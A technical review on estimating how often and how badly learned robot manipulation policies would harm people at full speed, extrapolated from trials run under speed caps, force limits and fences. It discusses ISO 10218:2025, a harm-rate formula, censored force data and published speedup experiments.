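# Extrapolating robot failure severity from tests run at capped speed and force

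## Speed caps, force limits and cages in robot trials, and what they leave unmeasured

A learned policy is a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into motion commands, trained on human demonstrations or by trial and error. Researchers mostly test these policies in capped trials, in which the robot moves more slowly than its eventual job requires, a controller or gripper limits the force it can apply, and a fence or light barrier keeps people at a distance. Anyone who wants to run the robot at full speed, the speed its job requires, has to estimate from capped trials how often it will hurt people and how badly.

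Severity here means how bad an outcome is, measured by force, energy or grade of injury. The harm rate is the number of harmful outcomes at or above a stated severity, per trial or per hour of operation. A harm rate of zero measured in a fenced cell at a quarter of working speed is accurate for that cell, but whether it carries over to a shop floor depends on how much harm the caps prevented.

### A typical trial

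*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly ordinary set-up on an unusual scale, with eight identical stations that each have two six-jointed arms. The arms practise jobs such as pushing pins into 4 mm holes while AI coding agents rewrite the training code. Thirty times a second, the policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs a target for the joints. Low-level controllers, running at 100 Hz, drive the motors towards that target. A safety layer surrounds both the policy and the controllers. The gripper closes with a bounded force instead of to a fixed width, so that a bad contact makes it stall instead of breaking something. The arms also have fixed bounds on where and how they may move, and when an arm crosses one, the software scores the attempt as a failure and resets the scene.

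In some set-ups, the safety layer also changes the robot's commands. *ContactRL* (2025) covers robots that touch people as part of their work, and it places a filter between the policy and the robot's driver. The filter leaves the policy network unchanged, but smooths the commanded velocity and limits the kinetic energy of the robot's hand to keep contact force under 50 N. Such a trial measures the policy and the filter together, so the success rate may not reflect dangerous commands that the filter corrected in time.

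### The caps and the reasons for them

A speed cap bounds how fast the robot moves, either throughout or only while someone is near. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, used the second kind when they ran learned controllers on an electric-motor production line for just over five hours with no fence. A laser scanner and a neural network watched the surroundings. If something entered a zone reaching 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the worktable, the arms dropped to 70% of nominal speed, and if it came into the inner zone they stopped. (The monitor was a research prototype, without safety certification.)

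A force limit caps the force a robot may exert, and laboratories implement it in quite different ways. Xiao and colleagues put it in the gripper. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), where an arm learns to assemble an industrial connector, the controller allows large forces while the arm moves freely and tightens the limit once it senses contact. Other systems use a protective stop, an automatic halt when a reading passes a monitored limit. The puzzle-assembling arm in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) stops at any external force above 5 N. *Compliance for Free* (2026) sets the threshold at 40 N for a robot that wipes a whiteboard, but applies it to an estimated force whose absolute value carries an offset. Because these thresholds differ so much, comparing one laboratory's count of stops with another's makes little sense.

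Separation, the third kind of cap, reduces exposure, which is how often people are within the robot's reach while it moves and how close they are to it. The humanoid in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) carries one-inch cubes between two workstations in a cell of about 3 m by 1.5 m. A conveyor closes off most of the perimeter and a light curtain guards the open side. A software boundary can also reduce exposure by confining the arm to part of its workspace.

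A human operator can also intervene before any of these caps takes effect. During training in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), one operator took over whenever the policy was about to leave its workspace or drop the object, and handed control back once the danger had passed. In the final evaluation, the operator could only press the emergency stop. The training success rates are therefore for the policy with an operator correcting it, and only the final evaluation allowed drops to happen.

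Most of the reasons researchers give for caps concern equipment. *AutoEval* (2025), a robot cell that evaluates policies around the clock, has a boundary to keep poor policies from wrecking the arm or the scene. *CHEQ-ing the Box* (Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe, 2025), which taught an arm to polish a curved workpiece, mentions nearby people as well as wear on the hardware. In its simulations, a standard trial-and-error algorithm with no restrictions learned the task but had more than 6,000 failures along the way, counting one per training episode. The same algorithm did not learn the task properly when held within speed, force and position limits. The paper's own method, which blends a hand-built controller with the learned one, trained on a real arm in eight hours with five failures.

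An emergency stop can itself cause a legged robot to fail. A factory arm bolted to the floor can lose power and stay where it is, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's emergency stop therefore has to run a fallback controller that keeps the robot balanced until it reaches a safe posture. From some states, no such controller can reach a safe posture in time.

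### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

The main international rules for industrial robots are in ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as partly completed machinery (ISO, 2025, introduction). Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool, the workpiece and the equipment around them. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to meet the essential requirements they cover in EU machinery law. The Robotic Industries Association publishes the US adoption of both parts.

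Part 2 requires a reduced-speed function, as well as emergency and protective stops. When active, the reduced-speed function must hold the robot to a set speed of no more than 250 mm/s, a figure inherited from older robot rules. The robot does not have to use this function in production, where it may move many times faster.

Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes, the first for machines too weak to pose much of a hazard. ISO's foreword confirms the classes and a new force test for them. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), written at INAIL, Italy's public insurer for workplace accidents, gives the limits, citing the final draft of the standard. A Class I robot must have moving parts of 10 kg or less, a top speed of 250 mm/s or less and a maximum force of 50 N or less. The 50 N limit is below the pain threshold for every body area in the University of Mainz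 study on which the standard relies. Robots that meet these limits may use less reliable safety circuits than other robots.

The class depends on the most the arm can do with no safety function restraining it. A strong arm that software holds to 250 mm/s therefore stays in Class II, however gently it moves in the trial. It still has that strength if the software limit fails, or when someone removes the limit for deployment.

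For applications that allow contact between robot and worker, Part 2 also gives force and pressure limits for each region of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) note in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the revision took these limits unchanged from a 2016 technical specification. It did drop the idea of a "collaborative robot". Only a whole application, including its tool and task, can now qualify as collaborative, so the same arm is a different case with a soldering iron than with a blunt gripper.

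Neither Part 1 nor Part 2 of the standard applies to consumer products or to service robots that the public can reach (ISO, 2025). Laboratories count as an industrial environment, so a laboratory where engineers test a future household robot can fit the standard's definition of a workplace, even though the home and any children living there fall outside it.

### From failure to contact to injury

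A failure mode is one distinct way of going wrong, such as a dropped object, a jam or a collision. If the modes do not overlap, the harm rate at or above a severity *s* is a sum over them:

H(s) = Σᵢ fᵢ × cᵢ × hᵢ(s)

Here fᵢ is the rate of failure mode *i*, per trial or per hour, cᵢ is the chance that such a failure leads to contact with a person, and hᵢ(s) is the chance that such contact does harm of severity *s* or worse. Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so the product doesn't assume that the steps are independent. The product holds for only one set of operating conditions, because every term may change with the speed, the force limit or the floor plan.

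As a hypothetical example, suppose an arm at capped speed collides with something twice in 100 hours, one collision in 50 involves a person, and one such contact in ten leaves a bruise. The arm then causes 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00004 bruises per hour, or one every 25,000 hours. If full speed doubles all three factors, the rate rises eightfold, to one about every 3,100 hours.

| Cap | Rate of failure | Chance of reaching a person | Chance that contact harms |
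|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | Changes it, up or down | Lowers it: more time to stop or step away | Lowers it: less energy in the blow |
| Force limit or force stop | Changes it: a hard push becomes a stall or a halt | Little direct effect | Lowers it, most clearly when the robot traps a body part |
| Fence or light curtain | Little direct effect | Lowers it, nearly to zero if the enclosure is complete | No effect, but nobody gets to observe it |

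The speed cap is the awkward one because it affects all three factors at once. In the motor factory, the speed setting determined whether the arm met every contact limit. Kim and colleagues calculated that their right arm's kinetic energy peaked at 0.295 J in the slow-down zone, where it ran at 70% speed. That was within their limits for a hand (0.49 J) and the chest (1.60 J), but 2.7 times their limit for the head and face (0.11 J). They excluded head contact from their scenarios because the arms work below 1.2 m, and noted that slowing to about 43% speed would satisfy the head limit too.

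Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so on the same path at nominal speed the arm would carry about 0.60 J, which also exceeds the limit for a hand. The safety case for hands therefore depends on the monitor detecting the hand before contact.

Counting failures for the first factor also requires checking how the robot moved, because it can complete its task and still do something dangerous on the way. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark that checks a robot's whole motion against safety rules, found violations in 29 to 42% of runs on one suite of household tasks, depending on the policy, including some runs that succeeded. It also measures how often a safety-relevant situation arises separately from how often the policy mishandles it, a split similar to the one in the formula above. Failed runs had roughly 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per situation as successful ones. A success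 rate from a capped trial is therefore a poor estimate of fᵢ, even before accounting for the effect of speed.

### Censored severity

A force stop ends the event at the threshold, so the trial doesn't measure how high the force would have gone. The severity is censored in the statistical sense, meaning that the log records only a lower bound.

*PAC-ACT* (2026) happens to show what such a stop would leave unmeasured. Its tests, apparently in simulation, recorded contact force at every control step and compared it with a safety threshold of 60 N. In the worst episode, a policy trained by imitation drove the arm into a rigid table with a peak force of 8,452.5 N, about the weight of a small car. After further training that rewarded low forces, the worst peak was 120.9 N. With a protective stop at 60 N, both episodes would have been logged as the same event. The simulated peak doesn't indicate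 how much force a real arm could exert, but the same information would be lost on real hardware.

A record censored at a force threshold shows how often forces exceeded any level up to that threshold, but gives only an upper bound on how often they would have exceeded higher levels. Another policy in the same comparison, the large pretrained model π0.5, went over 60 N in 88% of episodes. If those episodes had been stopped at 60 N, the share that would have exceeded 500 N could be anywhere from zero to 88%. The whiteboard trials in *Compliance for Free* avoid this problem by letting every run continue to its full length and counting afterwards how many would have triggered a stop. That is reasonable with a rigid eraser on a board, but would be unacceptable with a person in the way.

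Speed caps, fences and operator takeovers leave different gaps from those left by a force stop. When an arm moving at 250 mm/s hits a post, the sensor records the whole impact, but the force of a faster impact remains unmeasured. A fence prevents any human contact that could be measured, and an operator who takes over in time prevents the failure itself. Statistical methods for censored data can help estimate forces above the force stop's threshold, given an assumption about the shape of the distribution there. They can't estimate the force of an impact at an untested speed, which has to come from physics or from tests at that speed.

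## How learned policies fail when run at different speeds

The first factor in the harm-rate formula is how often each failure mode occurs. Capped trials measure this factor best, because an engineer can count dropped parts and jams in a fenced cell without anyone getting hurt, but the count holds only for the speed of the trial. Most of the evidence on how failures change with speed comes from several groups that, since 2025, have tried to make policies for robot arms run faster than the demonstrations they learned from. These policies are slow because they usually imitate a person steering the arm remotely, and people steer slowly and carefully.

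These groups use a speedup factor, which is execution speed divided by the task's nominal speed, usually the demonstrator's pace. Moving from a capped trial to full speed is also a speedup in this sense, provided the robot learned at roughly the capped speed.

### How a faster clock leads to a missed grasp

*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of the mechanism. In its system, the policy predicts a chunk, a short series of target poses for the robot's hand, and the low-level controller moves the hand from one pose to the next. The poses are 0.05 seconds apart in the demonstrations. To speed the robot up, the software keeps the same poses but shortens the interval, so in theory the hand traces the same path in less time.

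In practice the hand falls behind. A common type of controller acts like a spring and a damper, pulling the hand towards its target and resisting its velocity. At a steady speed *v* the two forces balance, and the hand trails the target by

lag = (damping ÷ stiffness) × *v*

*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the default settings of one such controller as 400 N/m of stiffness and 37 N·s/m of damping for the hand's position. Based on those two numbers alone (the controller also has a spring and damper at each joint), the hand would trail its target by 23 mm at 250 mm/s and 46 mm at 500 mm/s. A stiffer controller reduces the lag, and Arachchige and colleagues doubled the stiffness for their fast runs on one of their real robots. But when they added noise to the target poses in simulation, success fell more steeply with the stiff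 controller than with the soft one.

A lagging hand also produces camera images and joint readings that the training data doesn't contain. To isolate this effect, Arachchige and colleagues put a simulated robot into a state taken from a demonstration, had the policy plan once, and executed the first part of the plan at various speeds. They then compared the rest of the plan with what the policy would plan from the state the robot had reached. Over 200 trials, the two differed more as speed rose, with a long tail of severe mismatches. Each trial covered a single planning step, so earlier mistakes couldn't affect the result. In a full run, errors accumulate because consecutive plans differ and the hand jerks from one to the next, which puts it in positions even less like those in the training data.

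Delays also matter more at higher speeds. The real arm in *VOLT* (Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues, 2026) needs about 0.1 seconds to turn its observations into a new chunk of actions. In that time, the hand would travel 25 mm at 250 mm/s and 100 mm at 1 m/s. Corrections also become sparser, because *VOLT* speeds the robot up by skipping poses while keeping the same number of commands per second. At a speedup factor of 4, the hand travels four times as far between commands. When the robot missed a cup at that setting, the policy tried to correct the mistake, but by then the hand was far from the cup and in a position that no demonstration covered.

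The delay also sets a hard limit, because the robot must not use up its planned poses before the next plan arrives. Arachchige and colleagues derive the shortest workable interval between poses:

shortest interval = delay ÷ (poses per plan − poses reserved for joining one plan to the next)

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, 32 poses per plan and 4 reserved, the interval can shrink to about 3.6 ms, a fourteenth of the original 50 ms. A system that plans ahead like this will usually hit some other limit before reaching that interval. The simpler accelerated policy used for comparison often ran out of poses and paused in the middle of a task.

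Finally, the objects a robot handles gain momentum as it moves faster. In one of the simulated tasks in *SAIL*, a robot moving a can to a bin sometimes threw it out of the workspace at higher speeds. *SAIL* offers remedies for the robot's own motion but identifies the dynamics between robot and object as an unsolved problem. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues saw something similar on their real arm, where a tower of loose wooden blocks fell apart if the arm carried it too fast, even along a straight path. A robot that moves slowly enough never throws anything, so a capped trial may miss this failure mode. This matters for safety because a thrown object can hit someone beyond the arm's reach.

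The remedies in *SAIL* include the stiffer controller, a method for keeping consecutive plans consistent, and slower motion in delicate phases. With all of them in place, the simulated arm lifted a block 4 times as fast as the demonstrations without a failure, its largest speedup on any task. When fitting a square nut over a peg, it kept its success rate (86%) only by running 1.18 times as fast as the demonstrations. Without the slow phases, it ran 3 times as fast and succeeded 64% of the time. The researchers had also removed the simulated arm's torque limits so that motor strength wouldn't limit its speed, which makes the simulated speedups optimistic for a real arm.

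### Commands the arm cannot carry out

Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, instead attribute these failures to the limit on how far each command can move the robot's hand. Their simulated controller accepts 20 commands a second and moves the hand by at most 50 mm along each axis per command, or 1 m/s. Human operators already use between a third and two thirds of that limit. If software speeds up a demonstration by merging consecutive commands, many of the merged commands exceed the limit and the controller cuts them short. A policy trained on the merged data then learns commands based on positions that the arm never reaches.

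When the can-task demonstrations were sped up by factors of 1.5, 2 and 3, the share of commands over the limit was 30%, 60% and 72%. Policies trained on that data succeeded 87%, 60% and 1% of the time, compared with 92% at the original speed. The success rate for block lifting barely fell, and was 96% at both 1.5 and 2 times the original speed. The success rate for tool hanging, already only 16% at the original speed, fell to zero at double speed.

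The two explanations are compatible, since a command that the controller cuts short is also a tracking error. The newer one is useful in practice because an engineer can calculate the share of over-limit commands before the robot moves, but that share does not fully predict success. Li and colleagues built four versions of the can data with the same speedup and the same share of over-limit commands, and success still differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which phase of the task contained them.

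Another of their experiments tested how the success rate changes as the robot's hand strays farther from its path. They ran the robot at nominal speed, repeated each run with a random change of speed during one short window, and measured how far the hand strayed in that window. The success rate stayed close to normal until the deviation reached a threshold of between 40 and 90 mm, depending on the task and policy. Beyond that it dropped to between 15 and 40% and stayed there however far the hand strayed. It would therefore be hard to predict the drop from a trial in which the hand stays just under the threshold.

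The same study also found that a speedup factor can be a misleading measure of speed. When the commands of a finished policy for the can task were doubled, successful runs took only 13% less time, while the success rate fell by 26 points. At a speedup of 1.25, the controller cut short about three quarters of the commands in the transport phase, where the hand was already moving near its limit, but only 3% of those in the approach to the can. The extra speed therefore went almost entirely into the approach and the grasp, which the demonstrators had performed slowly. Comparing a trial at "half speed" with one at "full speed" requires the measured speed of the hand in each phase, because the software setting may not match the actual speed in either trial.

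### ParcelStow: one task at seven speeds

Studies of acceleration usually retrain the policy for each speed, so they compare different networks. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) ran the same networks at a range of speeds and counted the failures by type, which makes their experiment the closest match to the question of capped trials. Their benchmark, ParcelStow, is entirely simulated. A humanoid with a fixed base and a five-fingered hand picks up a 120 g parcel, turns it 90 degrees, carries it 33 cm and slides it into an open-fronted box with 10 mm of clearance on each side.

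The teacher is a scripted expert, a conventional program that moves the hand through fixed waypoints and computes a new command 50 times a second. It supplied 297 successful demonstrations at speeds drawn evenly from between half and twice nominal. The main learner, ACT-A, is a neural network that predicts 100 steps at a time and receives the speedup factor as an input. Double speed was therefore within its training range. Each combination of policy and speed ran for 100 episodes, with the same 100 starting conditions.

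The speedup applies only after the grasp. Picking up the parcel always takes the same time, so a full cycle lasts 14.1 seconds at nominal speed and 10.2 seconds at "double speed".

| Speedup factor | Expert successes (of 100) | ACT-A successes (of 100) | ACT-A failures by type | Expert's median peak force on the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 84 | – | 2.7 N |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | none | 3.1 N |
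| 1.5 | 99 | 91 | 9 misalignments | 4.7 N |
| 2 | 84 | 53 | 35 misalignments, 10 jams, 1 slip, 1 timeout | 5.7 N |
| 2.25 | 80 | 36 | – | 7.0 N |
| 2.5 | 29 | 0 | – | 8.1 N |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 13.6 N |

At nominal speed, the expert and ACT-A have 100 successes each. At double speed, their success rates differ by 31 points (95% interval: 18 to 44). Nobody could have predicted this gap from the results at nominal speed.

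Speed changes the mix of failures as well as their number. All nine failures at 1.5 times nominal speed were misalignments, in which the parcel ended up crooked or out of place. Jams, where the parcel gets stuck pressing against the box, appeared only at double speed. An engineer who stopped testing at 1.5 times nominal speed would have seen no jams in 100 episodes. The usual statistical bound would then have put the jam rate below about 3%, compared with the 10% observed at double speed.

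All 16 of the scripted expert's failures at double speed were jams, so it jammed more often than ACT-A even though it succeeded far more often overall. If jams are the dangerous failures, because force builds up in them, the expert was the worse policy in this respect. At double speed, ACT-A alone failed from 42 starting positions, the expert alone from 11, and both from 5. Testing the scripted expert at full speed in place of the learned policy would therefore miss many of the situations in which the learned policy fails.

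Slowing down also caused failures. At half speed the expert still completed every episode, but ACT-A failed 16 times in 100, even though its training included that speed. These failures remain unexplained. A half-speed trial would have overestimated the failure rate for a robot that works at nominal speed, and engineers might have looked for faults that never occur in use.

The expert's successes fell from 84 to none between 2 and 3 times nominal speed, with most of the drop between 2.25 and 2.5. Its arm joints were turning at less than 17% of their maximum speed, so the motors hadn't reached their speed limit. But the parcel's median tilt just before insertion grew steadily, from 2.2 degrees at nominal speed to 7.6 at double speed, 8.9 at 2.25 and 10.3 at 2.5. The task tolerates a final tilt of 10 degrees, and a steadily growing error is enough to cause a sharp drop in the success rate when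 the tolerance is fixed. The tilt was already growing while the success rate was still 99%, so logging such errors as well as outcomes in a trial can give some warning of a collapse.

Enwerem and colleagues also tested where ACT-A's failures begin. In separate runs at double speed, each policy picked up the parcel, then a shared controller moved the hand exactly as the expert would have. The controller succeeded 95 times after the expert's grasps but only 64 times after ACT-A's, although ACT-A never dropped a parcel on the way. Some of the difference therefore probably comes from small grasping errors that cause failures only when the rest of the task speeds up. Grasping itself runs at the same pace in every episode. The experiment can't separate the effect of these errors from the effect of contact between the parcel and the box.

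More training data helped much more at nominal speed than at double speed. With 50, 100 and 297 demonstrations, success was 27%, 44% and 100% at nominal speed, and 46%, 44% and 53% at double speed. A team that keeps collecting demonstrations until its capped trials look perfect may barely improve the policy at the faster speed used in deployment.

ACT-A also had lucky starting weights. Two more networks, trained on the same demonstrations from different random starting weights, reached 70% and 62% at nominal speed and 36% and 14% at double speed. A different kind of policy, which builds its plans by removing noise from random numbers, did slightly better at 1.5 times nominal speed (73%) than at nominal speed (68%) before falling to 54%. The downward trend is fairly convincing within this task, but the size of the drop varies too much between near-identical networks for any one figure to be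 treated as precise. The results also come from a single task with fixed friction, and the simulator gave the policies exact positions instead of camera images.

### Failures on real robots

In hardware tests, researchers mostly describe failures in words and seldom count them by type. Arachchige and colleagues tested two systems on seven tasks, using a single arm and a pair of arms, and ran each system ten times per task. In the accelerated runs, the robots picked up two cups at once, missed the eraser or the piece of rubber chicken when grasping, knocked into neighbouring cups, and dropped fruit when the motion became jerky. Their full system succeeded in 48 of 70 runs, and a plain accelerated policy succeeded in 34.

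Both systems had a commanded speedup of 5, but the full system's highest average speed on any task was about 3.2 times that of the demonstrations. It reached that speed when wiping a whiteboard, where it succeeded in 7 of 10 runs and the plain policy succeeded in 9. The authors suspect that the stiff controller couldn't adapt to sustained contact at high speed. The table of real-robot results includes no runs at normal speed, so it can't show how many of the failures were due to speed.

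Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues did include normal speed, and their results show that the effect of running faster depends heavily on which parts of a task are sped up. Their method uses a model that interprets video to mark the delicate parts of each demonstration, then speeds up the rest more. The resulting policies ran about twice as fast on average, and up to 2.57 times as fast, with no significant loss of success. When inserting a plug into a socket, success rose from 53% to 63% while the time fell from 46 to 19 seconds. They attribute such gains to the policies making fewer decisions per task, which leaves fewer chances for errors to build up.

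When the policy ran too fast for the low-level controller to follow, success on two tasks with cups fell by nearly 30%. The robot missed the cup, knocked it over or pushed it at the wrong angle. It didn't finish significantly sooner, because it spent the time it had gained correcting its mistakes.

*DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results, using a method that identifies delicate parts of a task by how consistently the demonstrators behaved in them. Across 11 simulated tasks, one type of policy succeeded 77% of the time at normal speed. Skipping every second command lowered that to 69%, while retraining on selectively accelerated demonstrations raised it to 82% at 2.1 times the speed. Some failures occurred because the grippers couldn't keep up with the faster commands, and raising the gripper's gain fixed them. In a real-world conveyor belt test, the original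 policy was too slow to scan the passing products, so a slow trial of a job like that produces failures that full speed would remove.

The low-level controller can matter more than the speed. Moon and colleagues had a real arm fold a towel using the same policy, at its recorded pace, with two different controllers. It succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts with a standard controller that jumps from target to target, and in 29 with one that plans a smooth motion within the robot's limits. Fast, stepped targets could also trigger the robot's safety reflex and halt it. On stacking cups, switching controllers made almost no difference, with 28 successes against 29.

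With the better controller, running faster had little effect on success. A model trained on demonstrations by people using a handheld gripper, who move faster than people steering a robot, gave the robot's demonstrations that quicker pace. The resulting policy stacked three cups in 3.50 seconds, compared with 6.02 for the unaccelerated one, and each succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. Training on just the fastest quarter of the demonstrations produced only 9 successes in 30. The drop in success at 2 times nominal speed therefore depends on the controller, the training data and the task, and a failure rate from a capped trial no longer applies if any of them changes before deployment.

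Another remedy is to let the policy practice at speed. *SpeedAug* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2025) first trains a policy on demonstrations accelerated by random amounts, then lets it improve by trial and error. In simulation, the policy became 2 to 3 times as fast, with success above 99%. On a real pick-and-place task, 16 minutes of practice raised throughput by a factor of 1.8 without lowering the success rate. The failures instead occur during practice. To reach double speed on the simulated nut-and-peg task, the policy had about 16,000 failed episodes, and one that started from demonstrations accelerated threefold had 79,000.

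### Task success as a measure of harm

None of these experiments put a person near the moving robot, and nearly all score an episode only by whether the robot completed the task. Arachchige and colleagues combine speed and reliability in a score that subtracts the same penalty for every failure, so throwing a can across the room lowers the score as much as running out of time. In the SafeManip benchmark, some episodes scored as successes also included incidents.

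While testing an unaccelerated policy with the standard controller, Moon and colleagues had to abort one episode because the robot ran away. They disclose this in an appendix, but their results include only the 30 episodes that followed. Leaving out the aborted episode is reasonable when measuring how many cubes a robot can put in a bin, but for a harm rate it would be the most important of the 31.

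Task failures and dangerous failures can also grow at different rates. Li and colleagues played 429 recorded motions to the controller of a simulated humanoid, which could follow all of them at normal speed without falling. They counted a run as failed if the robot fell or strayed too far from the motion. As the speed increased from 1.25 to 3 times normal, the share of failed runs rose from 5% to 73%, but the share that ended in a fall rose only from 4% to 13%. Most of the added failures were runs in which the robot strayed too far from the motion but stayed upright. Assuming that falls rise in proportion to failures would have overestimated falls at triple speed more than fourfold.

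Success rates also don't measure how fast the robot's hand moves. On 120 simulated household-style tasks, Moon and colleagues compared two policies with average speedups of about 2.4 and 2.5. The hand peaked at 0.52 m/s under the policy with the quicker human pace and at 0.69 m/s under the uniformly accelerated one. Even under the unaccelerated policy it peaked at 0.30 m/s, above the 0.25 m/s limit of the reduced-speed function in industrial robots, so a trial under that cap would have slowed its fastest movements.

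ParcelStow is the exception because it records a contact force at every speed. The expert's median peak force on the box was 3.1 N at nominal speed, 5.7 N at double speed and 13.6 N at triple speed, so tripling the speed multiplied the force by 4.4. These medians don't show the rare hard blows that would dominate a harm rate.

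## How force limits and automatic stops change the failures seen

A force limit usually changes the result of a robot's mistake without preventing the mistake. An arm that pushes a part against the rim of a hole still does so, but it stalls or halts instead of breaking the part. The number of failures in a capped trial can therefore stay the same, or even rise, while the damage disappears. To predict what would happen under a higher limit, an engineer needs to know which stalls and halts prevented worse failures.

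### How controllers limit force

Compliant control pulls the robot's hand toward its target like a spring, which is why the hand lags behind the target when moving fast. If the policy puts the target inside a table, the hand can't reach it and presses on the table with a force that grows with the remaining distance.

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for training real robots by trial and error, clip that distance before the controller uses it. When the hand rests against a surface, a spring of stiffness *K* with its distance clipped at *d* pushes with at most

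force = *K* × *d*

With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, clipping the distance between the target and actual positions to 2 cm limits the force to 20 N. Without the clip, a target 15 cm inside the table would produce 150 N, if the motors could supply it.

The 20 N figure applies once the hand and the target have stopped moving relative to each other. While the target is still advancing into the table, the controller's damping adds to the push. A common rule sets the damping at twice the square root of the stiffness, here 63 N·s/m, which adds about 16 N if the target moves at 250 mm/s. Luo and colleagues also give a strict bound for the worst case, in which the clipped distance flips from one extreme to the other within a single control step:

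force ≤ *K* × *d* + 2 × damping × *d* × control frequency

At 1,000 control steps per second, the second term is about 2,500 N, so the strict bound is too loose to be useful here. Neither formula includes the arm's inertia, which causes an initial force peak on impact before the controller can react.

The clip sits in the fast controller because the policy sends only ten targets a second. Fragile pins on a circuit board may need a clip of a few micrometres, and a policy that could only move in steps that small would take far too long to cross the table. In the fast controller, the clipped target moves with the hand, so the hand can still travel up to 100 × *d* between two policy commands. *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Fruit Harvesting* (2025) uses the same clip. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it for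 most of its tasks, but switches to a controller that commands forces directly for its two dynamic tasks, so *K* × *d* doesn't bound the force in those two.

With some controllers, the clip also caps speed. In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained assembly policies in simulation and ran them on a real arm, using a controller whose damping resists the hand's velocity. The hand stops accelerating when the damping force equals the clipped spring force, at a speed of *K* × *d* ÷ damping, or about 0.32 m/s with the numbers above. Doubling the clip distance would double both the force limit and that speed, so an engineer who loosens the clip for deployment may raise both caps.

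Their trials also provide a rough check of *K* × *d* on hardware. With policies trained without a penalty for high forces, raising the stiffness by 50% increased the mean contact force by 54% when inserting a peg and 45% when meshing a gear.

Torque limits act at the joints, so the force they allow depends on the arm's posture. A joint limited to 10 N·m can push with 20 N at the end of a 50 cm lever, but with 100 N at 10 cm. The standard controller in Moon and colleagues' towel test clamps the torque only after a target requires more than the limit. In their trash-binning test, the same policy placed no items with that controller and 444 an hour with a controller that plans within the limits. The two controllers also differ in stiffness, so the clamping may not explain the whole difference.

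Besides gripper limits and protective stops, some researchers use training to limit force. Noseworthy and colleagues give the policy a force threshold as an input and penalise it in simulation for exceeding that threshold. Nothing enforces the threshold on the real robot, although the underlying controller still has its clipping limit.

### Broken parts become stalls and timeouts

The clearest comparison of different force limits on the same task comes from a simulation in *FORGE-plus* (Rah and Oh, 2026), where an arm fitted a plastic gear onto a shaft with 0.4 mm of clearance. Each gear had a hidden breaking force of about 38 N, which varied between episodes. A language model chose a force limit of 10 N from a description of the part, and *FORGE-plus* compared this limit with three others over about 200 episodes each.

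| Limit on commanded force | Gears seated | Gears broken | Peak contact force, mean and maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N | 100% | 0% | 14.9 N, 20.2 N |
| 5 N below the gear's breaking force (about 33 N) | 50% | 50% | 33.9 N, 53.8 N |
| 60 N | 0% | 100% | 34.6 N, 47.1 N |
| 120 N | 0% | 0% | none, as the arm never reached the shaft |

Half the gears still broke under a limit set just below the breaking force, because the limit caps only the force that the controller commands, and the contact force rises above that. Even under the 10 N limit, the mean peak force was about one and a half times the limit.

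The 120 N result matters most for anyone planning to raise a force cap. The policy takes the force limit as an input, and it stopped working when given 120 N, which is far outside its training range. Raising the limit changed the robot's behaviour as well as its strength, so no calculation based on the 10 N runs would have predicted this failure.

Rah and Oh also made the gear slip 5 mm in the gripper, which tilted it so that it no longer fitted. With one gripper, a recovery routine that kept the original force limit seated 16 of 25 gears, broke 3 and ran out of time on 6. Raising the limit by a quarter after each failed attempt broke 24 of 25. With a different gripper, raising the limit in the same way broke none, and every trial timed out because the tilted gear never came under load. A timeout at a low force limit may therefore become a broken part at a higher limit on one machine but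 remain a timeout on another.

Simulated forces are only an approximate guide to real ones. *LABIT* (2026), a benchmark for industrial assembly, found that its simulator reproduced the timing and rough size of real contacts, but the forces still differed in magnitude and duration. This was partly because the simulator used nominal values for stiffness and friction, and small errors in how the real gripper held a part added sideways forces that the simulation lacked.

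On real hardware, limiting force can reduce failures. In 45 trials per method, Noseworthy and colleagues' policy threaded a small nut 69% of the time, with an average peak force of 14.5 N. A similar policy without force sensing, a force penalty or varied training conditions succeeded 40% of the time and peaked at 17.3 N. When they removed only the penalty, the nut slipped out of the gripper every time. High force was a cause of failure in this task, so trials under a low limit would underestimate the failure rate under a higher one.

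Safety layers can also turn accidents into refusals. *SEAR* (2026) audits failed real-robot runs in which language models had written the control programs. When the task was to put a banana in a bowl, no failed run dropped the banana, set it down beside the bowl or knocked the bowl. Every complete failure was a move that the program abandoned or that the surrounding system refused, through its safety guard, motion planner, joint limits or step budget. The success rate alone does not distinguish these failures from accidents. The audit also does not establish what would have happened if the system had allowed the refused moves.

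### Failures that the limits cause

Some tasks need more force than the limit allows. Noseworthy and colleagues tested a snap-fit buckle that takes 15 N to close, starting with a threshold of 7.5 N and adding 5 N after each attempt that the policy didn't classify as successful. In nine of ten trials the buckle closed on the third attempt, at 17.5 N, and in the other it closed on the second. The threshold caused the earlier failures.

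With a high force threshold from the start and more varied starting positions, the robot closed the buckle in only 6 of 10 trials. The researchers attribute the failures to an unstable grasp that let the part slip during contact. The task needs low force until the two halves line up and high force afterwards, so no single threshold suits both stages.

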